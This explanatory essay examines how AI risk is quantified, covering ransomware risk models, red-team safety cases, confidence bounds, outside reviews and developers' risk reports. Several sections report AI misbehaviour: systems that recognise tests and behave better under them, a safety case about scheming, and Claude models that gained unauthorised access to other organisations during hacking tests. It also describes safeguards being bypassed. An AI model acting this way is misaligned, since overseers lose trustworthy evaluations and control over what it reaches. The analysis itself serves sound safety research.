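To estimate the number of gangs, Murray and colleagues start with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who use ransomware supplied by its developers in return for a share of the takings. They assume that about 200 of these are gangs of the right size and that 40% of those gangs attack firms of this size. They also assume that 40% of the gangs attacking such firms use double extortion, and that 29% of those break in through software vulnerabilities. This leaves about ten gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. They settle on 200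 attempts per gang per year after making three rough estimates: 150 from the amount of work a gang could do, 350 from past successes, and 400 from how often a gang would need a payout to keep going.

An attack succeeds only if every stage succeeds.

| Stage | Most likely chance of success | Range (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Break in | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
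| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Map the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Gather data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keep control of the malware | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copy the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% | 60–90% |

The product of the nine probabilities is 6.4%. Each successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, because about 30% of victims pay and the average payment is about $550,000. Rounding the damage to $0.8 million gives

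10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year.

This calculation multiplies the most likely value of each input, but an expected loss requires averages. The two differ when a range extends further above the most likely value than below it. For quantities such as the number of gangs, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose average is the lowest value plus four times the most likely value plus the highest, all divided by six. If 1 and 40 are the limits, the average number of gangs is 13.5. Using averages for attempts and damage as well, while keeping the 6.4% unchanged, raises the total to about $180 million without changing the model's structure.

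### From benchmark scores to damage

Murray and colleagues measure AI capability with two benchmarks, Cybench (40 competition-style hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). They rank the tasks by difficulty and measure an AI system's ability by the hardest one it can solve. Experts then estimate what each parameter would be if attackers had such a system. This one scenario has ten parameters and five levels of difficulty, so each expert has to make 50 sets of estimates.

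Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again. By the formula for shared error, nine experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to fewer than two independent experts.

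The nine experts covered only the small-firm ransomware scenario. Murray and colleagues also asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to estimate values for all nine scenarios in the roles of five cybersecurity experts. One human expert reviewed the results for implausible values.

A Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates by repeatedly drawing a value for every parameter from the experts' distributions and calculating the total. It then records the spread of the totals. The results below come from 100,000 draws using the simulated experts. "Current" means the strongest systems of October 2025.

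| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely annual damage | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (simple multiplication) | – | $102 million | – |
| Current | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Solves every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The first two rows are calculated differently, so their similarity doesn't show that AI made no difference. The $102 million is a product of most likely inputs, while the $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution, which can lie far below its average. When Murray and colleagues compare averages, current AI raises the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, including this one. The uncertainty within each row is much greater than the difference between the rows. With current AI, the high estimate is about 200 times the low one, while moving from current AI to AI that solves every task less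 than doubles the most likely damage.

Current AI appears to lower the risk in the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues say this is partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. But the simulated experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average even if the attacks haven't changed.

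### What could be checked

Murray and colleagues had no data on actual damage to test the predicted effect of AI against. They could check the baseline against ransom payments, which in their model come to about $20 million a year for these ten gangs. If all of the roughly 3,000 affiliates earned at the same rate, the total would be about $600 million, reasonably close to one published figure of $813 million for 2024. This supports the rough size of the modelled payments, but errors in the number of attacks and their chance of success could cancel out. The comparison also leaves out recovery costs, which make up most of the damage.

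The language model's simulated experts gave probabilities within 6% of the nine human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, and the human panel's estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as large. The figures in the table may therefore be too low. Even agreement with the panel would not have proved much, because the humans had no outcomes to learn from. One of them apparently overlooked the baseline and gave an estimate a third as large.

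*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* argues that numbers make risk models easier to correct. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, analysts know they have to review it. This is an advantage over words like "significant", but it depends on how wide the forecast range is. Either $10 million or $1.5 billion in damage would fit the middle row of the table. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, though they think the models can help set priorities.

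### A safety case for safeguards against misuse

SaferAI's cyber models assume that attackers can use all of an AI system's capabilities. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that tries to prevent this. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards in place, the expected large-scale harm from its AI assistant does not exceed some threshold T.

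The evidence comes from a red team, a group that attacks a system to test it. Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Each member of the red team then tries to get past the safeguards, which produces a curve of how many requests that person got the system to fulfill over time. The developer adjusts these curves for safeguards it assesses separately, such as banning accounts, and extrapolates them into a smooth trendline.

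A developer needs more than this trendline to estimate expected harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trendline puts the time needed to obtain enough help for an attack at 100 hours. If 1,000 people a year try, 5% of them persist that long, and 1 in 100 of those goes on to cause $100 million of damage, the expected harm is

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 × $100 million = $50 million a year.

With T at $100 million, the claim holds. The red team measured only the 100-hour figure. If its members stopped after 40 hours, even that figure is an extrapolation, and it has the same weakness as the straight line, which fitted its data well but failed outside the range of that data.

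### Pathways outside the model

Murray and colleagues chose scenarios that were common in the past, realistic, and likely to become worse with AI. Each scenario is narrow. The ransomware one covers about ten of the 700 affiliates, so even nine such models leave out much of cybercrime. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop with 22 experts and suggest that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on the total risk. Several of the workshop's organisers and participants build such models themselves. A lower bound can help a defender choose between two protective measures, but a developer claiming that its risk is below a threshold needs an upper bound.

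Multiplying a baseline by the effect of AI cannot capture dangers whose baseline is zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers who attack the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If no amateurs do this today, the estimated number of attackers stays at zero whatever effect AI has. Analysts would instead have to choose an absolute number of future attackers, with no past cases to guide them. Murray and colleagues say that attacks nobody has yet imagined require a different approach.

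Bates's 2022 essay *Dissolving AI Risk*, an earlier example, carefully varied the parameters of a model of AI catastrophe but kept its structure fixed, and reported a headline risk of about 1.6%. For a reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that the model omits a route to catastrophe, and a 20% chance that such a route would lead to one, the omission adds about 2 percentage points, more than doubling the total. As with the developer's model, sampling the parameters more thoroughly would not reveal the missing route.

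The same limit applies to SaferAI's simulations. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that a safety case with many sub-claims needs very high confidence in each one. With 99% confidence in each of ten independent sub-claims, the confidence that all ten are true is only about 90%. The paper proposes giving every parameter a range and combining the ranges by simulation, which it says allows confident claims about the total. This works for errors in the parameters, but the 95th percentile of $1.75 billion still doesn't account for what the analysts left out.

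### Stages that depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities of the nine stages is correct if each probability assumes that all the earlier stages succeeded. Murray and colleagues ask their experts to assume success in the previous stage, which is equivalent if an attacker must complete every earlier stage to reach the next. The calculation becomes unreliable if an expert instead gives the average success rate for each stage separately. Suppose that half of all firms have defences so weak that every stage succeeds against them. The overall chance of success is then at least 50%, but multiplying the nine averages in the table, one of which is only 50%, gives 6.4%.

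Two of the model's main inputs also depend on each other. Murray and colleagues obtained their figure of 350 attempts a year by dividing the number of past successes by an assumed success rate of about 10%. If the true success rate is 5%, the same record implies 700 attempts, and the number of successful attacks is still 35. Errors in these two inputs therefore partly cancel. A simulation that varies them separately will sometimes combine many attempts with a high success rate, producing totals that are unlikely given the number of past successes.

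Dependence between parameters can also raise the risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. They say most current models nevertheless treat their parameters as independent. Modeling the dependence quickly becomes laborious, since five parameters have ten pairs that might be related and ten parameters have 45. Estimating all those relationships with little data could add more uncertainty than it removes.

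SaferAI's simulation handles one form of dependence well because it takes all its values from one expert at a time. Suppose one expert gives each of three stages a probability of 0.1 and another gives each 0.5. Multiplying the stages gives 0.001 for the first expert and 0.125 for the second, an average of 0.063. Averaging the experts at each stage first gives 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. The second result is lower because it ignores that the same expert gave the higher probability at every stage.

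### Three thousand tests that may count as thirty

Dependence matters just as much in safety tests. Suppose the invented developer runs 3,000 harmful prompts and its safeguards stop all of them. If p is the probability that a prompt gets through, and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/3000) = 0.001, or 0.1%.

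Now suppose the testers wrote the prompts by taking 30 basic tricks and rewording each one 100 times. If every version of a trick works or none does, the developer has really run only 30 tests. The bound becomes

1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095, or about 10%.

Both calculations use the same prompts and results. If the versions of a trick are only partly alike, the bound lies between the two calculated values. Testing new tricks would lower the 10% figure, but more rewording would not.

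The developer's model puts the yearly chance of an attempt at misuse at 0.1 and the chance that a safeguard failure leads to catastrophe at 0.1. With the first bound for the safeguards, the risk is at most 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.00001, far below the threshold of 0.001. With the second, it is at most 0.1 × 0.095 × 0.1 = 0.00095, only just below the threshold. Even the second bound assumes that the 30 tricks are a random sample of those attackers would use. If the testers chose tricks they already knew how to stop, neither bound holds.

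### Attackers and defenders who adapt

The ransomware model covers gangs that both copy and encrypt data. Murray and colleagues note that Cl0p, a well-known group, used to do both but now increasingly only steals data. Theft alone does not count as a success in the model, although the victim still suffers. It is also easier to carry out, since dropping the encryption stage raises the probability of success from 6.4% to 8%, the product of the other eight probabilities. If every gang made the same change, the model's measure of successful double extortion would fall to zero while more attacks succeeded.

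Attackers can also learn from each other. In the invented misuse case, each person needed 100 hours to get past the safeguards, and only 5% persisted. If one of them publishes a method that works in an hour, perhaps 60% of the others will use it before the developer blocks it. Expected harm then rises from $50 million to $600 million a year, six times the threshold. A red team whose members work separately would miss this danger, however accurately the developer measures their hours.

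Defenders adapt as well, but Murray and colleagues leave this out of their first models because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. Their results could be too high if defenders catch up. Jackson and colleagues describe a way to include defensive measures in a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which each event's probability depends on those that lead to it. Standard Bayesian networks can't contain loops, so they can't easily represent an attack that changes the defence and, in turn, the next attack. Analysts can add separate time steps or simulate attackers and defenders individually, but both methods need many more parameters. Otherwise, analysts have to rebuild their models often, and participants in the workshop doubted that the field has the resources for this.

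### From a benchmark to a real attack

A benchmark score may have little to do with the parameter that analysts use it to estimate. The last step of the ransomware scenario is persuading the victim to pay, and neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests negotiation. Murray and colleagues use Cybench for this step because it includes cryptography puzzles, and strong encryption might affect the negotiations. The simulated experts' most likely value for the probability of payment is 34% with current AI and 30% with AI that solves every benchmark task. A more capable system seems unlikely to make extortion less successful, so the drop probably reflects noise in the estimates or a poor match between the benchmark and the parameter.

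Measuring ability by the hardest solved task causes further problems. Two AI systems may solve different tasks, so that neither is clearly ahead. Once a system solves the hardest task on the scale, the mapping gives the same risk for that system and any more capable one that follows. Jackson and colleagues add that benchmarks are most useful for showing whether a capability exists, and do not measure how likely people are to use it or how much damage they would do. They see the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, which come closer to real conditions, as progress.

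A controlled trial could test individual links in the model. For example, researchers could give one group of novices access to an AI system, withhold it from another, and compare how often each group completes a stage of an attack. Jackson and colleagues recommend checking parts of risk models in this way. Detecting small effects would require large trials. By the simulated experts' estimates, current AI raises the chance of breaking in from 60% to about 66%. A trial would need roughly 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

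Murray and colleagues point out that trials can't cover every stage of an attack or every kind of attacker. Nobody can recruit a state's best hackers for a realistic espionage experiment, and a trial measures only systems that already exist. Jackson and colleagues also expect the baseline, how successful attacks would be without AI, to become difficult to establish as criminals use AI for more of their work.

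### Systems that behave differently under test

Workshop participants also worried about evaluation awareness, an AI system's ability to recognise when it is being tested. If a system behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results don't carry over to ordinary use. This problem differs from choosing too few prompts, because even a perfectly representative set could mislead the developer if something about the testing environment revealed the test to the system.

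Suppose the system recognises 27 of the developer's 30 tricks as tests and refuses for that reason alone. Those 27 results provide no evidence about its behaviour in use, which leaves three informative tests. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then

1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 0.63.

The bound on the yearly risk becomes 0.1 × 0.63 × 0.1 = 0.0063, more than six times the threshold. The developer can't calculate this bound from the test results, because a system that refuses only during tests produces the same results as one that also refuses in real use. The developer would need other evidence, such as a comparison of the system's behaviour in tests and in supervised real use.

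Jackson and colleagues see a related problem with using language models as simulated experts. Analysts would be asking AI systems to estimate the danger from systems much like themselves. As these systems become more capable, their estimates may become biased in ways that are hard to detect without outcomes to check them against. They don't reject this approach, since human experts are scarce and expensive, but they want people to supervise the process and test the estimates.

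### Building several models

Participants in the workshop broadly expected the field to need many risk models. Jackson and colleagues think comparing models with different structures may be the most defensible approach, because analysts can find out which assumptions cause the models to disagree. They say confidence in a result should rise when the models agree on it. They also think agreement about which protective measure works best may matter more for decisions than agreement about the annual damage.

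Jackson and colleagues are also interested in parts that different models could reuse, such as a common list of attack stages. Reuse would save work and make results easier to compare. SaferAI's models already take their stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' methods. But models that shared too much would have correlated errors, as climate models do. Teams could guard against this by sharing definitions and data while choosing their scenarios and causal structures separately.

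Jackson and colleagues also recommend recording the assumption behind each parameter, the evidence for it, and how confident analysts are in it. New evidence, such as a more capable AI system or an unfamiliar kind of attack, would then prompt a review of the assumptions it affects. In the ransomware model, such a record would link Cl0p's change of tactics to the assumption that 40% of gangs use double extortion. Analysts would still have to notice that the model needs a separate pathway for theft without encryption, not just a new percentage.

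## How far the climate arguments apply to AI safety cases

The critics of climate probabilities based their arguments on facts about climate models, and only some of those facts have a counterpart in AI. The table compares the two fields.

| Feature | Climate projections | AI risk figures |
|---|---|---|
| Small errors grow as the forecast runs on | Yes for weather, disputed for long-run climate | Only where effects feed back on their causes |
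| Different models share errors | Yes | Yes, through common tests, experts and assumptions |
| The forecast goes beyond the data | To a warmer world decades ahead | To new systems, tools and users months ahead |
| Well-confirmed theory limits the error | Partly, for global temperature | No |
| Outcomes can test the forecast | Rarely | Often for common harms, not for catastrophe |
| Behaviour changes in response to tests or safeguards | No | Possibly |

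### Where errors grow

The hawkmoth argument does not carry over directly to most AI risk models, which multiply a list of probabilities once. The argument is about models that apply the same equations again and again, so that a small error in the equations can ruin the forecast. If each of the nine stages in SaferAI's ransomware model were 1.1 times as likely to succeed as the analysts thought, the whole attack would be about 2.4 times as likely to succeed. That is a large error, but it doesn't keep growing with time, and the analysts can work out its size in advance.

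The climate arguments become more relevant when an effect feeds back on its own cause, as when AI systems help to build better AI systems. Suppose analysts expect the ability of such systems to double every six months, but it doubles every four. Their forecast is too low by a factor of two after one year and by a factor of eight after three. Attackers who learn from their failures create another loop. These errors grow more smoothly than those in the pond example, but a simple chain of probabilities does not account for them. Analysts should look for such loops before they trust a chain, especially if the estimate covers many years.

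### Shared errors with little theory to limit them

The argument about shared errors applies more strongly to AI than to climate. Climate models may all omit the same process, but conservation of energy still limits how wrong they can be about global temperature. AI developers have no theory that sets a comparable limit. Touzet and colleagues explain that training fits a system's internal parts to data, so nobody has a blueprint from which to predict what the system will do.

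Safety engineers have criticised AI safety cases on related grounds. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that in these cases, developers mostly call a system safe because they found no problems when testing it for release. Aerospace engineers also test their planes, but they mainly argue that they made careful decisions throughout the design to reduce the chance of harm. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to argue the same way, for instance from their choice of training data.

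This would help with structural error, because a good design can give reasons to expect safety in situations that nobody tested. But the developer has to know what its design decisions achieve. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report early evidence that filtering the training data can prevent a model from learning complex subjects in science and engineering, but does not reliably remove simpler tendencies such as toxic language. A careful design decision may therefore support only some parts of a safety case.

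Touzet and colleagues compared five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance. All five combined probabilistic estimates with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. AI developers can rarely give such guarantees, so a risk figure in an AI safety case has to support more of the conclusion than it would in those fields.

Extrapolation is also a problem for AI, though over shorter periods. Suppose the invented developer's safeguards failed in 0.25%, 0.5% and 1% of attempts for three successive systems. If the trend continued, the rate for the next system would be 2%, raising the yearly risk from 0.0001 to 0.0002. If the rate instead jumped to 10%, the risk would be 0.001, which is the threshold. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists sudden changes of this kind as a limitation of the assessment in its *Risk Report* (2026). Unlike a climate scientist projecting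 the 2080s, a developer can at least test the new system before releasing it.

### What repeated testing can settle

The lack of observed outcomes is as serious a problem for estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe as for projecting the climate of the distant future. Ziosi and colleagues note that there is no relevant historical data on loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. For more common harms, AI analysts are much better placed than climate scientists because they can repeat a test thousands of times, change one safeguard and run it again.

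The developer's analysts can also score their forecasts. Suppose they make 200 separate forecasts in a year, each giving a 10% chance that some type of fraud will exceed a set level. If the forecasts are right and the outcomes are independent, about 20 of the events should happen. If 40 happen, the analysts have almost certainly been too optimistic, because that many would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 such years. A climate scientist might not get as much evidence about 30-year averages in a lifetime.

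Developers do not yet make full use of this advantage. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies disclose little about how people use their models, and that public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports. Even methods that score well on fraud might not work for catastrophes.

Fast development lets analysts correct a risk model within months, but it also means that the outcomes they have observed may come from systems that no longer exist. A developer with 95% confidence in its figure of 0.0001 would need 21 years without a catastrophe to bring the worst-case bound below 0.001. If the developer replaced its system every six months, it would have to argue that all 42 systems used over those years were alike in the relevant ways.

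### People who rely on the safeguards

An AI system may recognise a test and behave differently because of it, whereas measuring the atmosphere does not change how it behaves. The AI system may also gain new tools, memory or training between the test and its use, and the people around it change too.

Suppose an automated monitor catches 90% of dangerous actions and human reviewers catch 90% of the rest, so that 1% get through. After some months of good results, the reviewers come to trust the monitor, read less carefully and catch only half of what it misses, so that 5% get through. If these are the developer's safeguards, the yearly risk has risen from 0.0001 to 0.0005, although the system and the monitor would score the same as before in any test.

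A climate model that was adequate for some purpose last year is probably still adequate for it today, but an AI risk model can become inadequate even if its developers made no mistakes. A safety case therefore needs to specify when somebody will recheck the model.

### Tests that were not isolated

Several incidents in 2026 show how a risk model can omit a pathway that looks obvious afterwards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet.

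An analyst who assumed the isolation would hold would have drawn no pathway from a test to a real organisation, so the probability of this harm in the model would have been zero. Now that isolation has failed, adding a step for it is easy, but estimating the probability of that step is still hard. The same outside partner built all the tests involved, so the four incidents may be closer to one failure than to four independent ones.

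Searching for further cases raised a similar difficulty. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but this search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. The second search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but finding four known cases is weak evidence of how many unknown ones a search would miss. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what the four looked like.

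A risk model can also include a safeguard that is not operating. According to San Juan 8's *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores*, a Spanish-language news report, some traffic at Anthropic bypassed its filters for dangerous biology questions from May 2025 to April 2026. The traffic came from outside contractors who collect human ratings of the AI models' answers, and involved about 50,000 people and some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later found 1,197 conversations that might be worrying. Its manual review found no clear case of someone gaining significant help towards a weapon, but Anthropic still raised its assessment of the risk.

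The effect of such a gap depends on whether attackers find it. If 1% of the developer's traffic bypasses its safeguards and attackers are spread evenly across all traffic, the chance that the safeguards fail rises from 0.01 to about 0.02, and the yearly risk doubles to 0.0002. If all the attackers find and use the unprotected route, the safeguards fail every time, and the yearly risk is 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.01, ten times the threshold.

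### How much confidence a safety case can support

No theory or record of outcomes settles whether an AI safety case is sound, so some researchers have tried to measure confidence in the case directly. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains confidence using a weather forecast. If a forecaster says tomorrow will be sunny, and such forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20, a listener can be 95% confident in this one. The 95% describes the forecasting method and its reasons, so it applies even when the forecast is itself a probability.

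One study applied Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases, to a small part of a case about cyberattacks. This part had seven components, all of which had to hold, so 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each. The study reached this figure both by multiplying seven independent probabilities of 0.993, which gives about 0.95, and by adding seven doubts of 0.7%, which gives about 5%. The sum is an upper limit on the total doubt even if the components fail for related reasons.

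The hypothetical developer needs 99.91% confidence in its figure to justify release on a worst-case basis. With seven components, it would need about 99.99% confidence in each. That much confidence seems hard to justify for a judgement about how attackers will behave next year. Barrett and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for a complete safety case, which has many more components, though they note that independent arguments for the same claim could help.

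An analyst's final confidence may also be high mainly because it started high. If an analyst was 90% confident before the tests and 95% confident after them, the tests provided much weaker evidence than if the analyst had started at 50%. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the change in confidence as well as the final level. They also show why varied evidence is more informative. Suppose an analyst is 90% confident that the safeguards work. A new set of tests would pass with probability 0.95 if they do and 0.3 if they don't, so a pass raises the analyst's confidence to about 97%. Rewordings of the old tests might pass with probability 0.99 if the safeguards work and 0.98 if they don't, so a pass leaves the analyst's confidence at about 90%.

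Many practitioners distrust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews in which 13 of 19 people who work with safety cases had a negative view of quantitative confidence methods and one had a positive view. They also cite a study by Graydon and Holloway, who found that some methods give implausible results and that their proponents usually illustrate them with examples instead of testing them. Assurance 2.0 responds to such concerns by using numbers only after checking that the argument is logically sound. It concedes that the absolute values mean little and recommends using them to compare arguments or decide where to do more work. This can help improve a safety case, but it doesn't help a board that has to know whether its confidence is 95% or 99.91%.

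One way to make a confidence figure more informative is to separate evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, do this with three numbers, much like Lohn's triplets. With r independent observations for a claim and s against it, the numbers are

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

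Thirty-eight observations in favour and none against give a belief of 0.95, no disbelief and an uncertainty of 0.05. With 950 in favour and 48 against, the belief is again 0.95, but the disbelief is 0.048 and the uncertainty only 0.002. A developer in the first position should collect more evidence, while one in the second knows about 48 failures and should fix them.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

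In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans to cause such harm. It used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have enough of both.

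In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers led by Stephen Barrett question whether severe harm requires stealth. They spent about a day a week on the case for three months. DeepMind had reasoned that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers offer two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both times, someone with access to an important system made a change without hiding it, and the ordinary checks failed to stop it.

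The Knight Capital example is weaker because the reviewers count a financial loss as severe only if it exceeds $1 billion, and Knight Capital's did not. Both events were also accidents, while the safety case was about deliberate action by an AI system. But the CrowdStrike failure, which caused an estimated $2 billion of losses in the United Kingdom alone, is enough to refute the general claim about humans. The structure of DeepMind's argument therefore omitted a possible route to harm, which better tests of stealth would not have revealed.

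The reviewers graded the evidence in words, on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They found moderate confirmation that the model lacks top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak confirmation that this holds in real use. They gave the same two grades for situational awareness. They declined to give numbers because the inputs would be highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing. This seems sensible, since a precise calculation from the test scores would not have settled those disputes.

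The reviewers did want DeepMind to say more about the remaining risk. DeepMind had listed several defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step in the argument, but had neither estimated the resulting risks nor explained why they were acceptable. The reviewers recommend that developers state their confidence in the main claim, or at least name the parts they consider weakest. They also ask what observation would make the case invalid, because the case relies on models lacking certain abilities and developers are working to add some of them.

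The review applied a demanding standard. The reviewers judged the case as support for a deployment decision, although they were unsure whether DeepMind had used it that way or had written it only as research. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of people defending their own work. They also say the gaps reflect the state of the field and not only DeepMind's practice.

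### How developers put risk into words

Anthropic's published assessments give their overall conclusions in words. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that misaligned models (models that pursue unintended aims) would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview that April. The table gives the conclusions of these three assessments and the one from August.

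| Date | Models assessed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models deployed in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Models covered by the second Risk Report | Low |

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason for the change in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), another reading of the same document, notes that the rating for AI systems automating AI research stayed at "low", but with less conviction, because the models had reached the top of the best tests.

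A reader can tell from the wording that the risk has risen, but not by how much. The hypothetical developer's board would release at a risk of 0.0001 and wait at 0.002, but people could reasonably call either risk "very low". A developer could attach a range of probabilities to each rating, as the IPCC does, even if the ranges were wide.

Verbal estimates also make it hard to check how separate pieces of evidence add up. Anthropic's August report claims that severe misalignment which is unknown and present across a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support this. Experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely", while experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of the actual training each make it "somewhat unlikely".

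Suppose that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35% (both numbers are invented), and that each argument alone would move someone from 50% to one of these figures. Together, the four arguments would lower the probability to about 2% if they are independent, but only to about 20% if they all rest on the same evidence. As with the 30 climate models, the conclusion depends on how much the arguments overlap. Models that recognise tests could make both the experience with earlier models and the assessment of current ones misleading, which Anthropic lists as a limitation.

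The August report also includes a separate claim that "Threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the analysis covers the pathways that matter. Stating this openly is useful because it gives critics a definite claim to attack. The incidents during supposedly isolated tests are a reason to examine that claim closely.

Outside reviewers can do this only if they have enough access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Reviewers who see only a report can find gaps in its reasoning, but they can't check whether a safeguard it describes is actually switched on. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages,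 but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Ziosi and colleagues describe similar arrangements in early AI audits, where developers often chose and paid the assessor and could sometimes block bad results.

### What the European code asks for

In the European Union, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out voluntary safety commitments for developers of the most advanced models. CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Lohn's brief, explains that developers have to assess the probability and severity of every systemic risk they identify. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls this risk modelling and estimation a major advance on what companies were doing.

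The code does not require numbers. According to Ziosi and colleagues, a developer may give a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, or describe a risk as "moderate", or describe its probability as "unlikely" and its impact as "high". A developer can therefore follow the code and still leave readers unsure which side of a numerical threshold the risk is on.

The code's more important requirement may be the safety margin. A developer has to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and people getting around its safeguards. If the invented developer allows a factor of two for each of these, its figure rises from 0.0001 to 0.0008, which is still below the threshold of 0.001. With a factor of 2.5 for each, the figure rises to about 0.0016 and the developer should wait. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often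 leave out such margins. They also note that in American aviation the regulator, not each company, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

### Reasons to give a number and reasons to distrust it

Touzet and colleagues give four reasons for quantifying AI risks, none of which requires the total risk estimate to be accurate. Numbers make it easier to compare scenarios and to weigh risks against benefits. They show at which step AI adds most to the danger, and so where protection would help most. Analysts can break a numerical estimate into parts and check those parts against incidents or experiments. They can also state how uncertain each estimate is.

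The same paper warns that people give too much weight to numbers, especially precise ones. Ziosi and colleagues add that a single score can hide uncertainty and the different ways a harm might happen. They also worry about safety cases in general, which cannot rule out unknown dangers and may create a false sense of safety. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely confirm an earlier decision.

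The risk of false authority is a strong objection to letting a number settle a decision, but replacing the number with words doesn't answer it. "Very low" can also reassure a board that should be worried, and it is harder to prove wrong. If a developer states a risk of 0.0001 and gives the three inputs behind it, a critic can challenge each input and recalculate the total. The danger is greatest when someone sees only the total and uses it to approve a release. How much support a figure needs therefore depends on how people use it.

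### Four uses of a figure

**Ranking safeguards** is the least demanding use of a risk model, and errors shared by the estimates can make the ranking more reliable. Suppose the two safeguard designs compared earlier have estimated risks of 0.0001 and 0.0003, each with a typical error of a factor of ten. If the errors are independent, the chance that the first safeguard is really better is only about 63%. If their correlation is 0.9, because the same mistakes affect both figures, the chance is about 86%. Analysts should list the pathways that each safeguard leaves open alongside the figures, since an omission that affects only one safeguard can reverse the order. They should also repeat the comparison with a model of a different form.

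The developer can **find the weakest assumption** by changing one at a time and seeing how much the total risk changes. The total was about 0.0006, given a 5% chance that the developer's argument is unsound and a risk of 0.01 if it is. Halving the failure rate of the safeguards lowers this total by 8%, while halving the chance that the argument is unsound lowers it by 42%, so the developer should work on the argument first. These percentages depend on rough guesses, but the guesses would have to be far off to change which comes first.

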